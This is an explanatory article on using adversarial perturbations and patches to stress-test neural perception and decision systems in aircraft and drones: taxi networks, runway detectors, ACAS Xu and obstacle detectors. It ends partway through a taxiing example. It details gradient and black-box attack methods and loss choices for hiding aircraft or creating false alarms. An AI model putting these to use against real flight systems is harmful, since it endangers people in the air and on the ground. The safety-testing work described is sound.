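# Small adversarial perturbations as a way to generate safety-critical tests for AI flight perception and decision systems

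## What is tested, and why do small input changes matter in flight?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learned program, chosen by optimisation or search to make the program's output wrong. Engineers use such changes to test the neural networks in aircraft and drones that find a runway in a camera image, detect other aircraft, estimate how far an aircraft has strayed from a taxiway centreline, or choose a manoeuvre. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which a training procedure sets from example data. Because no engineer writes the rule that leads from input to output, reviewers cannot check it line by line for errors. Testers have to find errors by trying inputs, and there are far too many possible camera images to try them all.

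### From camera to rudder and back

A learned flight system runs in a loop. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023), a public image collection and simulator for aircraft collision avoidance, divides this loop into steps. A camera on the aircraft takes an image, and a perception module searches it for other aircraft and estimates where they are (the state estimate). A controller uses the state estimate to select a manoeuvre, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes its next image from the new position.

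The taxiing problem that Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, set up in a flight simulator puts numbers on this. A Cessna taxis at 5 m/s, and a camera on its right wing takes one picture per second. A neural network turns each picture into two numbers, the offset d from the centreline in metres and the heading angle θ in degrees. A fixed formula then gives the rudder command r:

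r = 0.015 d + 0.008 θ

If a change in the picture raises the estimate of d by 2 m although the aircraft has not moved, the rudder command rises by 0.03, as much as it would for a real heading error of 3.75°. The aircraft covers 5 m under that command before the next picture arrives. If the next estimate is right, the controller steers back with little harm, but another error in the same direction takes the aircraft further off course. This changes the pictures that follow, which now show the taxiway from an angle that may be rare in the training data.

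### The systems under test

The network in that example is a taxi network, the best known of which is Boeing's TaxiNet. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that TaxiNet keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the runway centreline. Julian and colleagues trained a much smaller network that takes a greyscale image of only 8 by 16 pixels, partly because a small network is quicker to analyse.

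Runway detectors are used in vision-based landing, in which a camera backs up satellite navigation and the instrument landing system's radio beams. In *LARD 2.0*, a dataset of landing images, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) assume three stages: a network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds features inside the box, such as the four runway corners, and a geometric calculation derives the aircraft's position from the corners. They also state the detector's operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work. These include clear weather, a distance of 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold, and a position within 3° either side of the approach line.

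An error in an early stage of this chain can carry through to later stages. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) warn that detection errors could compromise the whole landing guidance system. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) report that the standard geometric calculation had a median position error of about 70 m over 1,000 images when it used the true corner positions, and about 201 m when it used corners found by a network, even without any perturbation.

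Airborne obstacle detectors look for other aircraft. Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues built one into a complete avoidance system for small drones and flight-tested it for about 80 hours (*Demonstrating ViSafe*, 2025). The detector processes images from two cameras eight times a second, and another network discards detections that do not show an aircraft. In the fastest encounters the two aircraft closed at 144 km/h, so the gap shrank by 5 m between images.

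ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, uses seven numbers rather than images to describe an encounter: the distance, bearing and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5° or 3° per second. The scores were originally stored in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, too large for certified avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) presents a neural network that approximates the table in a thousandth of the space.

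Drones can avoid obstacles using hand-written algorithms or learned policies. PX4-Avoidance, an open-source add-on to the PX4 autopilot, uses hand-written algorithms to plan a path around obstacles from depth-camera data. A learned policy replaces all or part of such a planner with a neural network trained on demonstrations or by trial and error. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in their survey, *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, that with a learned policy, perturbing the perception stage can directly alter low-level control.

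### What counts as a small change

The term "adversarial example", for an input that carries an adversarial perturbation, goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network f classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that produced the wrong label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

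Here m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps each value between black and white. The search succeeded on every image tested, with changes that a person could hardly see. A fair share of the altered images also misled other networks, including some trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

Testers often turn the problem round. They fix how large the change may be and look for the worst output. The limit is the perturbation budget, usually written δ or ε, and the usual measure is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single input value:

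‖r‖∞ = maxᵢ |rᵢ| ≤ δ

With pixel values between 0 and 1, a limit of δ = 0.035 allows each pixel to change by up to about 9 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. All the pixels can change at once, so the 8-by-16 taxi picture can have 128 separate small changes. A network that outputs a number instead of a label is robust around x if no change within δ shifts the output by more than a stated tolerance. For ACAS Xu, the same norm limits the error in each distance, angle and speed.

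How a tester searches for perturbations depends on their access to the network. With white-box access, the tester can read the network's weights and compute its gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each input value. A tester with black-box access can only supply inputs and observe outputs. Many tests combine the two. For example, Julian and colleagues used an analysis tool that reads the taxi network's weights but treated the flight simulator as a black box.

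Whether the loop is closed matters even more. An open-loop test runs the network on single recorded inputs, and the outputs don't affect what comes next. In a closed-loop test, each output moves the aircraft and so determines the next input. A closed-loop test scenario needs a start state, an environment and a sequence of inputs or disturbances, so that another engineer can replay it. The two kinds of test can give different results. Smyers and colleagues cite earlier work in which the detector that scored best on recorded images did not give the best results in the task it was used for. A closed loop can correct an isolated error, but it can also let a run of modest errors add up.

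These ideas reached aviation within a few years. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast way to compute perturbations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, then applied the L-infinity definition to an ACAS Xu network at five arbitrarily selected inputs. They found an adversarial input within δ = 0.05 at two of them and proved that none existed even within δ = 0.1 at the other three. A follow-up, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), dealt only with adversarial robustness. These results were open-loop, and the taxi experiments of 2020 then tested image perturbations in a closed loop. Open-loop work continues, and Theau and Ducoffe still test single images. Research on the underlying phenomenon also continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial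 Perturbations* (2026).

### Missed detections, false alarms and avoidance failures

A missed detection is a real object or runway that the perception module fails to report. In the AVOIDDS simulator, the controller receives the intruder's state only if the detector has found the intruder, so after a miss the aircraft flies on. With eight images per second, missing one has little effect. A full second of misses at a closing speed of 144 km/h leaves 40 m less in which to turn away. On a landing approach, the geometric calculation needs at least four runway corners. With fewer, the aircraft loses its visual position fix, possibly when satellite navigation is jammed and the crew has few other ways to determine position.

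A false alarm, in which the system reports an object or hazard that is not there, can make an aircraft manoeuvre needlessly. An aircraft flying at 50 m/s that turns at 3° per second for ten seconds ends up about 130 m (420 ft) to the side of its planned track and 30° off its heading. If another aircraft was flying abreast of it, 800 ft away on that side, the gap is now less than 400 ft and closing. Kapoor and colleagues note that certain types of aircraft cannot circle as a safety measure and would crash if they tried. Developers therefore treat needless alerts as a matter of safety as well as comfort. Katz and colleagues set out to prove, among other properties, that ACAS Xu gives no unnecessary turning advisories, and AVOIDDS measures how often a system issues alerts as well as how often aircraft come too close.

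AVOIDDS defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft being less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same time. An avoidance failure is a flight that breaks the required distance to an aircraft or obstacle, or ends in a collision. A missed detection can cause an avoidance failure, but one can also happen when perception works correctly. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found the compressed system unsafe even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that only flies straight.

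### Why testers search instead of flying at random

Julian and colleagues first ran ordinary tests of their taxi controller, with 400 simulated runs from random start positions under four kinds of cloud. After 20 seconds, no run was more than about 1 m from the centreline. Even with no failures in 400 runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 400 at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to conditions like those tested. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had failed, the same calculation would give a limit of 1 in 500,000. Katz and colleagues call such testing insufficient to show that a network has no faulty behaviour.

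Testing with random noise can easily miss small input changes that cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image seldom hits. One of their networks for handwritten digits misread none of its training images under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 5% of them when the standard deviation was 0.3. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of only 0.058 made it misread every digit.

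A simplified calculation shows why computed perturbations have more effect than random ones of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of networks, so suppose that perturbing any one of 128 pixels shifts the output by one unit, and that these shifts add up. Pushing every pixel in the harmful direction shifts the output by 128 units. If the directions are random, most of the pushes cancel and the typical shift is √128, or about 11 units. Even the best of 5,000 random attempts reaches only about a third of the maximum. The taxi experiments included nearly the same comparison. At each step a program drew 5,000 random perturbations within δ = 0.035 and kept the one with the greatest effect, and the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m from the centreline. With computed perturbations of the same size, it strayed more than 10 m, which counted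 as leaving the taxiway.

Random tests can find common failures. In the taxi experiment of *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for judging networks from samples, 381 random samples were enough to reject the claim that an aircraft with noisy camera images would be within 1 m of the centreline at least 90% of the time. Random sampling can also match a directed search when there is little to vary. Theau and Ducoffe changed only the roll angle of landing images, and a standard gradient-based search did no better than random trials because it got stuck at local maxima of the error. The case for a directed search is strongest when failures are rare and the input has many dimensions.

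The search methods come largely from research on attacks, but testers can use them without assuming an attacker. An attacker needs a way to get the perturbation into a flying aircraft, and much of the security literature covers such ways. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists many, including forged radio signals that trigger spurious avoidance advisories. A tester owns the system and can set any pixel to any value. The tester wants to know whether a failure exists within the perturbation budget, whatever might cause it. On a real taxiway, the cause could be a skid mark, a puddle or a spot of paint.

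The weakness of this reasoning is that natural disturbances, such as puddles, are unlikely to produce the worst pattern, because of the same cancellation that makes random tests inefficient. Finding a failure therefore does not show how much it matters. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) showed adversarial examples from an ACAS Xu network to specialists on the system, who accepted them as valid but considered them border cases of no great importance. Adaptive stress testing, the method behind the taxi experiments, addresses this problem by searching for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

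### Pixels, worlds and patches

Testers change three things, and a limit on the size of one kind of change does not carry over to the others. The first is the sensor data, either pixel values or the distances and angles that go into ACAS Xu. This change is the easiest to define and compute with, but a pattern of 128 tiny brightness shifts may not match any scene a camera could record.

A tester can instead make a small change to the simulated world, for example to the wind, the time of day, the position of an obstacle or the attitude of the aircraft, and let the simulator work out the image. A change that is small in flight can alter some pixels greatly. If the aircraft rolls by 5°, which Theau and Ducoffe class as light turbulence, the edges of the runway fall on different pixels, and some of these go from dark to bright. This would exceed any reasonable limit on pixel changes, so it makes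 more sense to limit the roll in degrees. That limit can also be compared with the operational design domain, the conditions that the designers specified. At distances under about 2,600 m, the position error could exceed 1,000 m on more than nine in ten of Theau and Ducoffe's images only when the added roll reached roughly 15°. Bougacha and colleagues allow at most 10° of roll in the last 2,500 m, so some of those failures probably lie outside the design domain.

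The remaining kind is the adversarial patch, a visible printed or displayed pattern optimised to mislead a vision system. A patch is limited in area but not in contrast, so pixels inside it may take any value while those outside stay the same. Stickers on road signs are the familiar case, and Ghazanfari and colleagues list patches that hide an aircraft from a camera. A network that withstands every change within δ = 0.035 may still fail when a patch is in view. Skid marks and puddles resemble patches more than faint noise, since they cover part of the taxiway and can change its appearance a great deal.

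## How is a small perturbation aimed at a missed detection or a false alarm?

To look for a particular failure, a tester has to express it as a number that a program can push up or down. This number is the loss. During training it measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make it small. A tester leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

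maximise J(θ, x + r, y) subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

J is the loss, θ the weights, x the original image, y the correct answer and r the perturbation. Because the tester fixes the budget ε in advance, results are easy to compare across images, for example as the share of objects that a detector loses at ε = 2/255. For the search for the smallest change, the survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) gives a form that a program can solve:

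minimise c‖r‖₂ + J(θ, x + r, l)

The constant c weights the size of the change, and l is again the wrong label. For each image, the search gives the distance to the nearest error it found.

### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues solves the fixed-budget problem approximately, in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss, with one number per pixel value. The program runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and works backwards through the layers to get the gradient. It adds ε to every pixel value with a positive gradient and subtracts ε from every one with a negative gradient, then resets any value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit. Only the sign of the gradient matters because the L-infinity norm limits the change to each pixel value separately, so a smaller change to one does not allow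 a larger change to another.

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other perturbation within the budget could do better. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and a full step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) credits the method to Madry and colleagues and describes it as a stronger, iterative extension of the one-step method. Its update rule is:

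xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Π is the projection, which sets any pixel outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For example, a pixel with brightness 120 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 and a budget of two brightness steps may move between 118 and 122. If α is half a step, four upward updates bring the pixel to 122. A fifth would bring it to 122.5, so the projection sets it back to 122. If the sign of the gradient then flips, the next update lowers the pixel to 121.5.

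PGD also starts at a random point within the budget. According to *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark for the reliability of detectors and image-segmentation networks, this is because an earlier iterative method always started from the clean image, needed many steps, and could still end up close to where it began. Starting several runs from different points and keeping the worst result improves the chance of escaping a poor local maximum, but a run that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

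### A detector with 10,000 pixels

A linear detector is simple enough to work through by hand. Let it look at a region of 100 by 100 pixels and compute

z = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where z is the log-odds that an object is present, b is a constant and p is the confidence. Each of the 10,000 weights wᵢ is either +0.01 or −0.01. The detector reports an object when p is at least 0.5, which is the same as z being at least 0. The budget is ε = 2/255, or about 0.00784, so no pixel changes by more than two brightness steps.

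To hide an object, the tester darkens each pixel with a positive weight and brightens each pixel with a negative weight. All 10,000 changes lower z, by a total of

ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ| = 0.00784 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 0.784

An object detected at confidence 0.62 has log-odds z = ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.490. The perturbation lowers z by 0.784 to −0.294, a confidence of about 0.43, and the detector misses the object. Reversing every sign in the perturbation raises z by the same amount. A patch of background at confidence 0.38 then goes from −0.490 to 0.294, a confidence of about 0.57, and the detector produces a false alarm.

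Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each pixel's change. The changes mostly cancel, and the shift in z has a standard deviation of

ε × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.0078

A typical random perturbation moves the confidence from 0.62 to about 0.618 or 0.622. Hiding the object would take a shift of more than 62 standard deviations, so no realistic number of random trials would find this failure. The computed perturbation has √10,000, or 100, times the effect of a typical random one, compared with about 11 times for the 128-pixel taxi picture. By the same reasoning, the factor is more than 1,000 for a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, which has 1.2 million values.

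Deep networks will not follow this arithmetic exactly, although *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes them as nearly linear. The example also overstates the attack's effect, because pixels that are already black or white can change in only one direction. An object with a confidence above about 0.69 would still be detected, since its log-odds exceed 0.784. The attack is most likely to hide objects that the detector barely finds, such as distant aircraft or runways in haze.

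### When the gradient is out of reach

A tester often cannot compute the gradient, perhaps because a supplier delivers the detector as a sealed unit. If the unit outputs a confidence score, the tester can estimate the gradient by finite differences, raising one pixel value at a time by a small amount h and dividing the resulting change in the loss by h. This takes 10,001 queries for the 10,000-pixel detector, compared with one forward and one backward pass with white-box access. Practical methods use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once or varying only a few properties of a pattern. *ColorFD* (2026) uses finite differences to guide patches that hide aircraft from detectors in remote-sensing images. It reports better results than the black-box method it was compared with, and results comparable to or better than those of leading white-box attacks.

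Some search methods use only the network's final output. *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (2026) presents one for networks that locate body joints, a task much like locating runway corners. In each round, the program draws a set of candidate perturbations of equal size, feeds them to the network, and measures how far each one moves the predicted joints relative to the size of the person. It uses these measurements to guide the search. A tester could use the same procedure on a runway network by measuring the error in the corners instead.

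The comparison in that work is also a good model for flight tests because it allows as many queries for random noise as for the attack. The best of many random draws does more damage than a single draw, so a search that uses 5,000 queries should have to beat the best of 5,000 random draws. Otherwise, part of its apparent advantage comes from having more attempts.

The tester can also train or obtain a substitute network for the same task, compute the perturbation on it with full white-box access, and apply the result to the sealed unit. This relies on the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that many adversarial examples also mislead other networks. Later researchers designed perturbations specifically to transfer between networks. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* describes a method by Wei and colleagues whose perturbations work both on detectors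 that first propose regions and then classify them and on detectors that predict all boxes in one pass. A failed transfer is weak evidence that the sealed unit is robust, because the perturbation may have fitted the substitute too closely.

### One perturbation for many images

The methods so far compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the tester optimises over a whole collection of N images:

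maximise (1/N) Σᵢ J(θ, xᵢ + r, yᵢ) subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

In the linear example, the worst perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, so it is universal and lowers the log-odds by 0.784 on every image. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, so a universal pattern is a compromise. At the same budget, it can never be more effective on an image than the best perturbation for that image alone. The tester has to measure its effect on images that were not used in the optimisation, because otherwise the result may only show that the pattern fits the images it was optimised on.

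A universal perturbation suits disturbances that stay the same while the view changes, such as dirt on a lens or a fault in the image sensor. It also doesn't have to be recomputed for each image, which helps in tests where a sequence of images affects how an aircraft moves. Most adversarial patches are universal. The designer optimises one pattern over many images, with varying size, rotation and brightness, and places it on each new object.

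### How the loss selects the failure

An object detector outputs a list of candidate objects for each image, whereas an image classifier gives a single answer. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) defines each candidate by an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that it contains an object, and a box, described by the coordinates of two opposite corners. Many detectors add a class confidence, such as one for "aircraft". A perturbation can change any of these numbers.

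A perturbation that raises the detector's ordinary training loss makes its list of detections less accurate, but does not control whether objects are missed or falsely detected. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) runs PGD on such a loss and counts both removed and injected boxes as successes. That is enough for a study of defences, but a flight test needs to separate the two because a missed aircraft and a falsely detected one lead to different manoeuvres.

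To provoke a missed detection, the tester lowers the scores of the candidates on the object. Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas, in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, minimise the average product of class confidence and objectness:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ confᵢ · objᵢ

A perturbation designed to cause a missed detection lowers the detection's score below the detector's threshold, for instance 0.4. If an aircraft has a class confidence of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.8, its score is their product, 0.72. Lowering the objectness to 0.44 brings the score just under 0.4, even if the class confidence does not change.

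To cause a false alarm, the tester picks a place with no object and maximises the same product there. The background candidate with the highest score usually needs the smallest change, but it may not be the most useful one for a safety test. A false aircraft straight ahead can trigger an avoidance turn, whereas one far off to the side may have no effect on the flight. The tester may therefore have to restrict the search to the part of the image that affects the controller.

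A detector reports an object in the wrong position when it gives a high score to a wrong box. The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, boxes with areas of 6 and 9 share an area of 1, so the IoU is 1/(6 + 9 − 1) = 1/14. Minimising the IoU moves or reshapes the box. Once the boxes no longer touch, the IoU stays at 0 wherever the box goes, so a tester who wants to push the box further away has to use the distance between the boxes' corners instead.

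An attack on runway corners needs far smaller shifts. In an image 1,024 pixels across with a 60° field of view, as in LARD 2.0, a runway 45 m wide covers about 13.3 pixels from 3,000 m away. If a perturbation made it appear one pixel wider, and the distance were estimated from the width alone, the estimate would drop by more than 200 m, to about 2,790 m. A real solver also uses the runway's length and the other corner positions, so its error will differ.

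Theau and Ducoffe maximised the error in the aircraft's final position estimate instead of the error in the corners. The standard geometric solver is not differentiable, so they replaced it with one that is, and compared the two on 1,000 images. With the true corners, the replacement's median error matched the standard solver's. With corners from the network, its median error was 238 m, compared with 201 m for the standard solver, and it produced some much larger outliers. Its gradients are therefore a good guide when the corners are nearly right, but less reliable when they are far off. Any failure found using the replacement needs to be checked on the solver the aircraft will use.

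### Thresholds and duplicate boxes

A detector discards candidates below a confidence threshold before passing the rest to other aircraft systems. A perturbation therefore only has to move a candidate's score across the threshold to add or remove a detection. In the linear example, a shift of about 1.25 brightness steps per pixel would have been enough to hide the object.

Lowering the detection threshold makes an object harder to hide but a false alarm easier to create. Suppose the linear detector used 0.25, the value in Theau and Ducoffe's experiments, instead of 0.5. Hiding the object at confidence 0.62 would then take a budget of about 4/255, twice the original 2/255. But even with the original budget, any background at a confidence above roughly 0.13 could become a false alarm, compared with 0.31 at the higher threshold. A test that tries only one kind of failure could make a threshold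 change look like an improvement in robustness.

The remaining candidates often include several for the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by keeping the candidate with the highest score, deleting every other candidate whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeating this with those that are left. For example, three candidates on one aircraft might have scores of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55, with a score threshold of 0.5. If the perturbation lowers only the first score to 0.43, the detector still reports the aircraft from the second candidate. The perturbation must push all three scores below the threshold to cause a missed detection, but it can cause a false alarm by raising just one background candidate above it.

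A loss that averages the scores of all candidates, like that of Shrestha and colleagues, can be low even when the detector still reports the object. For example, scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.70 average 0.27, but the object is still detected. Minimising the highest score matches the goal of a missed detection exactly, but the gradient then acts on only one candidate at a time, so the search may have to lower the scores one after another.

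Duplicate removal can also cause errors. Take two square boxes, 10 pixels wide, on the same aircraft, with one shifted 2 pixels to the side. Their IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. With a limit of 0.5, the detector deletes the one with the lower score. If a perturbation increases the shift to 4 pixels, the IoU falls to 60/140, or 0.43, so the detector keeps both boxes and reports two aircraft. The detector can also delete the correct box and keep a misplaced one with a higher score, but only if the two overlap enough. In this example, that limits the sideways error to 3.3 pixels, a third of the aircraft's width.

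The detector either keeps or deletes each candidate box, so the deletion step gives the search no useful gradient. Testers can instead compute the loss on the full list of candidates, before any are deleted, and then run the complete detector to see whether the intended failure occurs. Deletion also complicates formal analysis. Cohen and colleagues analysed a network that predicts a single box and left duplicate removal for future work.

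The landing chain of Theau and Ducoffe keeps only the candidate with the highest confidence. If a perturbation makes another candidate rank highest, the estimated position jumps. This could matter most at airports with several runways, which handle 80% of commercial air traffic according to Bougacha and colleagues. If a parallel runway ranked highest, the solver would match its corners to the coordinates of the intended runway, and the aircraft's estimated position would be off by roughly the distance between the two runways.

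Results also depend on how the tester scores a complete miss. Theau and Ducoffe recorded a position error of 5,000 m when the detector found no runway or fewer than four corners. Their safety limit was 1,000 m, so every miss counted as a position failure. An aircraft can respond to a missing position by switching to another source or breaking off the approach, but it gets no warning from a confident position that is 1,000 m wrong. The share of images with errors above the limit does not separate these two cases.

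### Experiments on aerial images

Most experiments on aerial detectors use patches instead of faint noise over the whole image. *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* (2026), from the Beijing Institute of Technology, tested patches on YOLOv8, a widely used detector that finds all objects in a single pass. The patches were optimised against the location and class losses together, which normally requires white-box access, and were meant to cause both missed detections and false alarms. The average attack success rate was 78.86%, far above that of random noise, and it stayed above 65% when patches were moved between YOLOv8 models of different sizes. These rates combine missed aircraft with false ones, which the designer of an avoidance system would want counted separately.

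The images came from *MAR20*, which contains 3,842 Google Earth pictures of military aircraft at 60 airports. They show aircraft from directly above, mostly with the full outline of wings and tail visible against the ground. A camera for obstacle avoidance looks roughly along the horizon, so other aircraft appear from the front, the side or behind, often as small shapes against sky or hills, and grow as they approach. The study provides good evidence that aircraft detectors of this type are vulnerable to computed patterns, but little evidence of how large a perturbation would need to be to hide an aircraft on a collision course.

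*The Vanishing Truth Patch* (2026) also used MAR20. Its patches adapt to the size of each aircraft, and they hid aircraft from YOLOv3 and two sizes of YOLOv5 more often than the comparison methods did. ColorFD was tested beyond digital images, with printed patches on four model aircraft in front of a fixed camera. The detector missed all four aircraft.

Shrestha and colleagues used drone images from VisDrone, a collection of more than 10,000. With white-box access to four versions of YOLOv5, they optimised patches that covered 30% of an object's box. They also made patches of the same size from random noise, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of the object. The scores below are the mean average precision of the small version with pre-trained weights. This measure runs from 0 to 1, rewarding correct boxes and penalising missed and false ones.

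| Objects | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Trucks | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Buses | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| People | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| All | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that a patch's pattern matters more than the fact that it covers part of the object. The figures support this for people, where a random patch accounts for less than a quarter of the total loss, and for cars, where it accounts for a little over a quarter, but not for trucks and buses, where it accounts for more than 70%. Truck and bus detections were already fragile, and almost anything placed on the vehicle would have hidden many of them. The random patches are needed to separate the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of covering the object.

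The success rate also depended on patch size. When the patch grew from 20% to 30% of the box, the share of previously detected cars that disappeared rose from 41% to 78%. Patches this size are large perturbations compared with pixel noise, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the perturbation.

Shrestha and colleagues' patches also worked on networks that had not been used to make them. The car patch had a success rate of 78.1% on the network it was made on, 75.7% on a network of the same design trained from a different starting point, and 69.0% and 79.0% on two versions of the larger YOLOv5. They regard these differences as within the error of their repeated experiments. However, all four networks belong to one family and use similar final layers. *URAdv* (2025), which also tested patches on VisDrone images, reports success rates of 82.0% with white-box access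 and 78.5% on other architectures. Its training images included simulated rain, snow, fog, frost, blur and sensor noise, so that the patches would keep working in poor conditions. A tester can use the same approach to exclude failures that disappear when the image is slightly blurred.

*On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection* (Chen and Chu, 2024) reviews this field and lists 14 studies of ordinary cameras, nine of which used patches. Its definition of aerial detection covers observation of targets from above, including by satellite, so most of this literature concerns downward views from aircraft or satellites. Its division into digital and physical attacks needs care, because it lists the work of Shrestha and colleagues as physical although they added the patches to stored images and left physical trials for later.

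Object size also makes these results hard to apply to collision avoidance. Shrestha and colleagues removed every object that covered less than 0.05% of the image, to leave enough room for a patch. With the 1,024-pixel landing camera described above, an aircraft with an outline 10 m wide and 3 m high would be about nine pixels wide at 1 km. It would not reach the 0.05% limit until it was about 200 m away, which is five seconds before collision at a closing speed of 144 km/h. At the distances where an avoidance system has to make its first detection, a patch on the other aircraft would be only a few pixels across, so perturbing the surrounding sky or the whole image would be a more relevant test.

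### Runway and airborne detectors

Few attacks on runway detection networks have been published. In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024), Li, Angelov and colleagues applied seven attack methods, including the fast gradient sign method and PGD, to 2,221 synthetic and 103 real test images from the first version of the LARD landing dataset. Without any defence, their network had an average error of 52.5% on the perturbed synthetic images and 59.1% on the perturbed real ones. Adversarial training, combined with their other changes, reduced these figures to 21.4% and 29.0%.

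These percentages are average errors over six quantities (the distance along the approach, two angles of the approach path, and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll), not rates of missed runways. Li and colleagues give no perturbation budget, no random-noise baseline and no clean-image results for the undefended network. Four other runway networks in their comparison had errors of 22.8% to 28.6% on clean synthetic images, so the perturbations may have roughly doubled the error, but this estimate is indirect. The seven methods also measure the size of a change in different ways, so an average over all of them does not correspond to any one budget. The experiment shows that standard attacks can disrupt a runway network, but it does not show how small a change is enough to do so.

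Cohen and colleagues state their budgets, but they calculated guarantees rather than running attacks. They took a small network and 40 synthetic images of one airport in Iceland, and tried to prove that no perturbation within the budget could bring the IoU of the runway box below 0.5. They succeeded for 97.2% of the boxes at ε = 0.0004 and for 27.8% at ε = 0.0008. One brightness step in an ordinary image is about 0.0039, so the larger budget is only about a fifth of a step. The method overestimates what a perturbation can do, so an attack may fail even on an image without a proof. A tester would most like to see measurements at about one to ten brightness steps, a range between these tiny budgets and the unstated ones of Li and colleagues.

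No pixel-noise attack on a LARD-trained detector appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Theau and Ducoffe tested a detector trained on LARD 2.0 against changes in camera roll and contrast. They chose these over pixel noise, which they argue fails to capture what a moving aircraft encounters. Their objection is fair for estimating how the system will behave in service, but it has less force for finding detections that a small change could overturn, because a pixel-level search can test thousands of directions at once while roll and contrast provide two.

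Published attacks on airborne detect-and-avoid models are even harder to find, although the materials for them are public. AVOIDDS (Smyers and colleagues) provides 72,000 labelled images of other aircraft, with varied light, weather, location and relative position. A tester could attack a detector trained on these images, measure missed detections and false alarms separately at several budgets, and compare the results with those from random noise given the same number of queries. The results would be most useful if broken down by distance, since missing an aircraft at 200 m leaves far less time to turn than missing it at 2 km.

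## How do image errors build up into a flight failure?

A wrong output on a stored image does not show what the aircraft would have done next. For taxiing, a short calculation gives an idea. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied a TaxiNet network whose two estimates, the offset p in metres and the heading error θ in degrees, set the aircraft's turn rate u:

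u = tan(−0.74 p − 0.44 θ)

If the angles are small and the bracket is in degrees, the aircraft turns 0.74° per second for each metre of estimated offset and 0.44° per second for each degree of heading error. Suppose it is rolling along the centreline at 5 m/s when the network's offset estimate suddenly becomes 2 m too large. If the error lasts one second, the aircraft turns a little over 1°, drifts about 0.2 m to the side and comes back. If the error persists, the aircraft is about 1.6 m off the line after ten seconds and eventually settles at 2 m, where the estimate is zero because the true offset and the error cancel.

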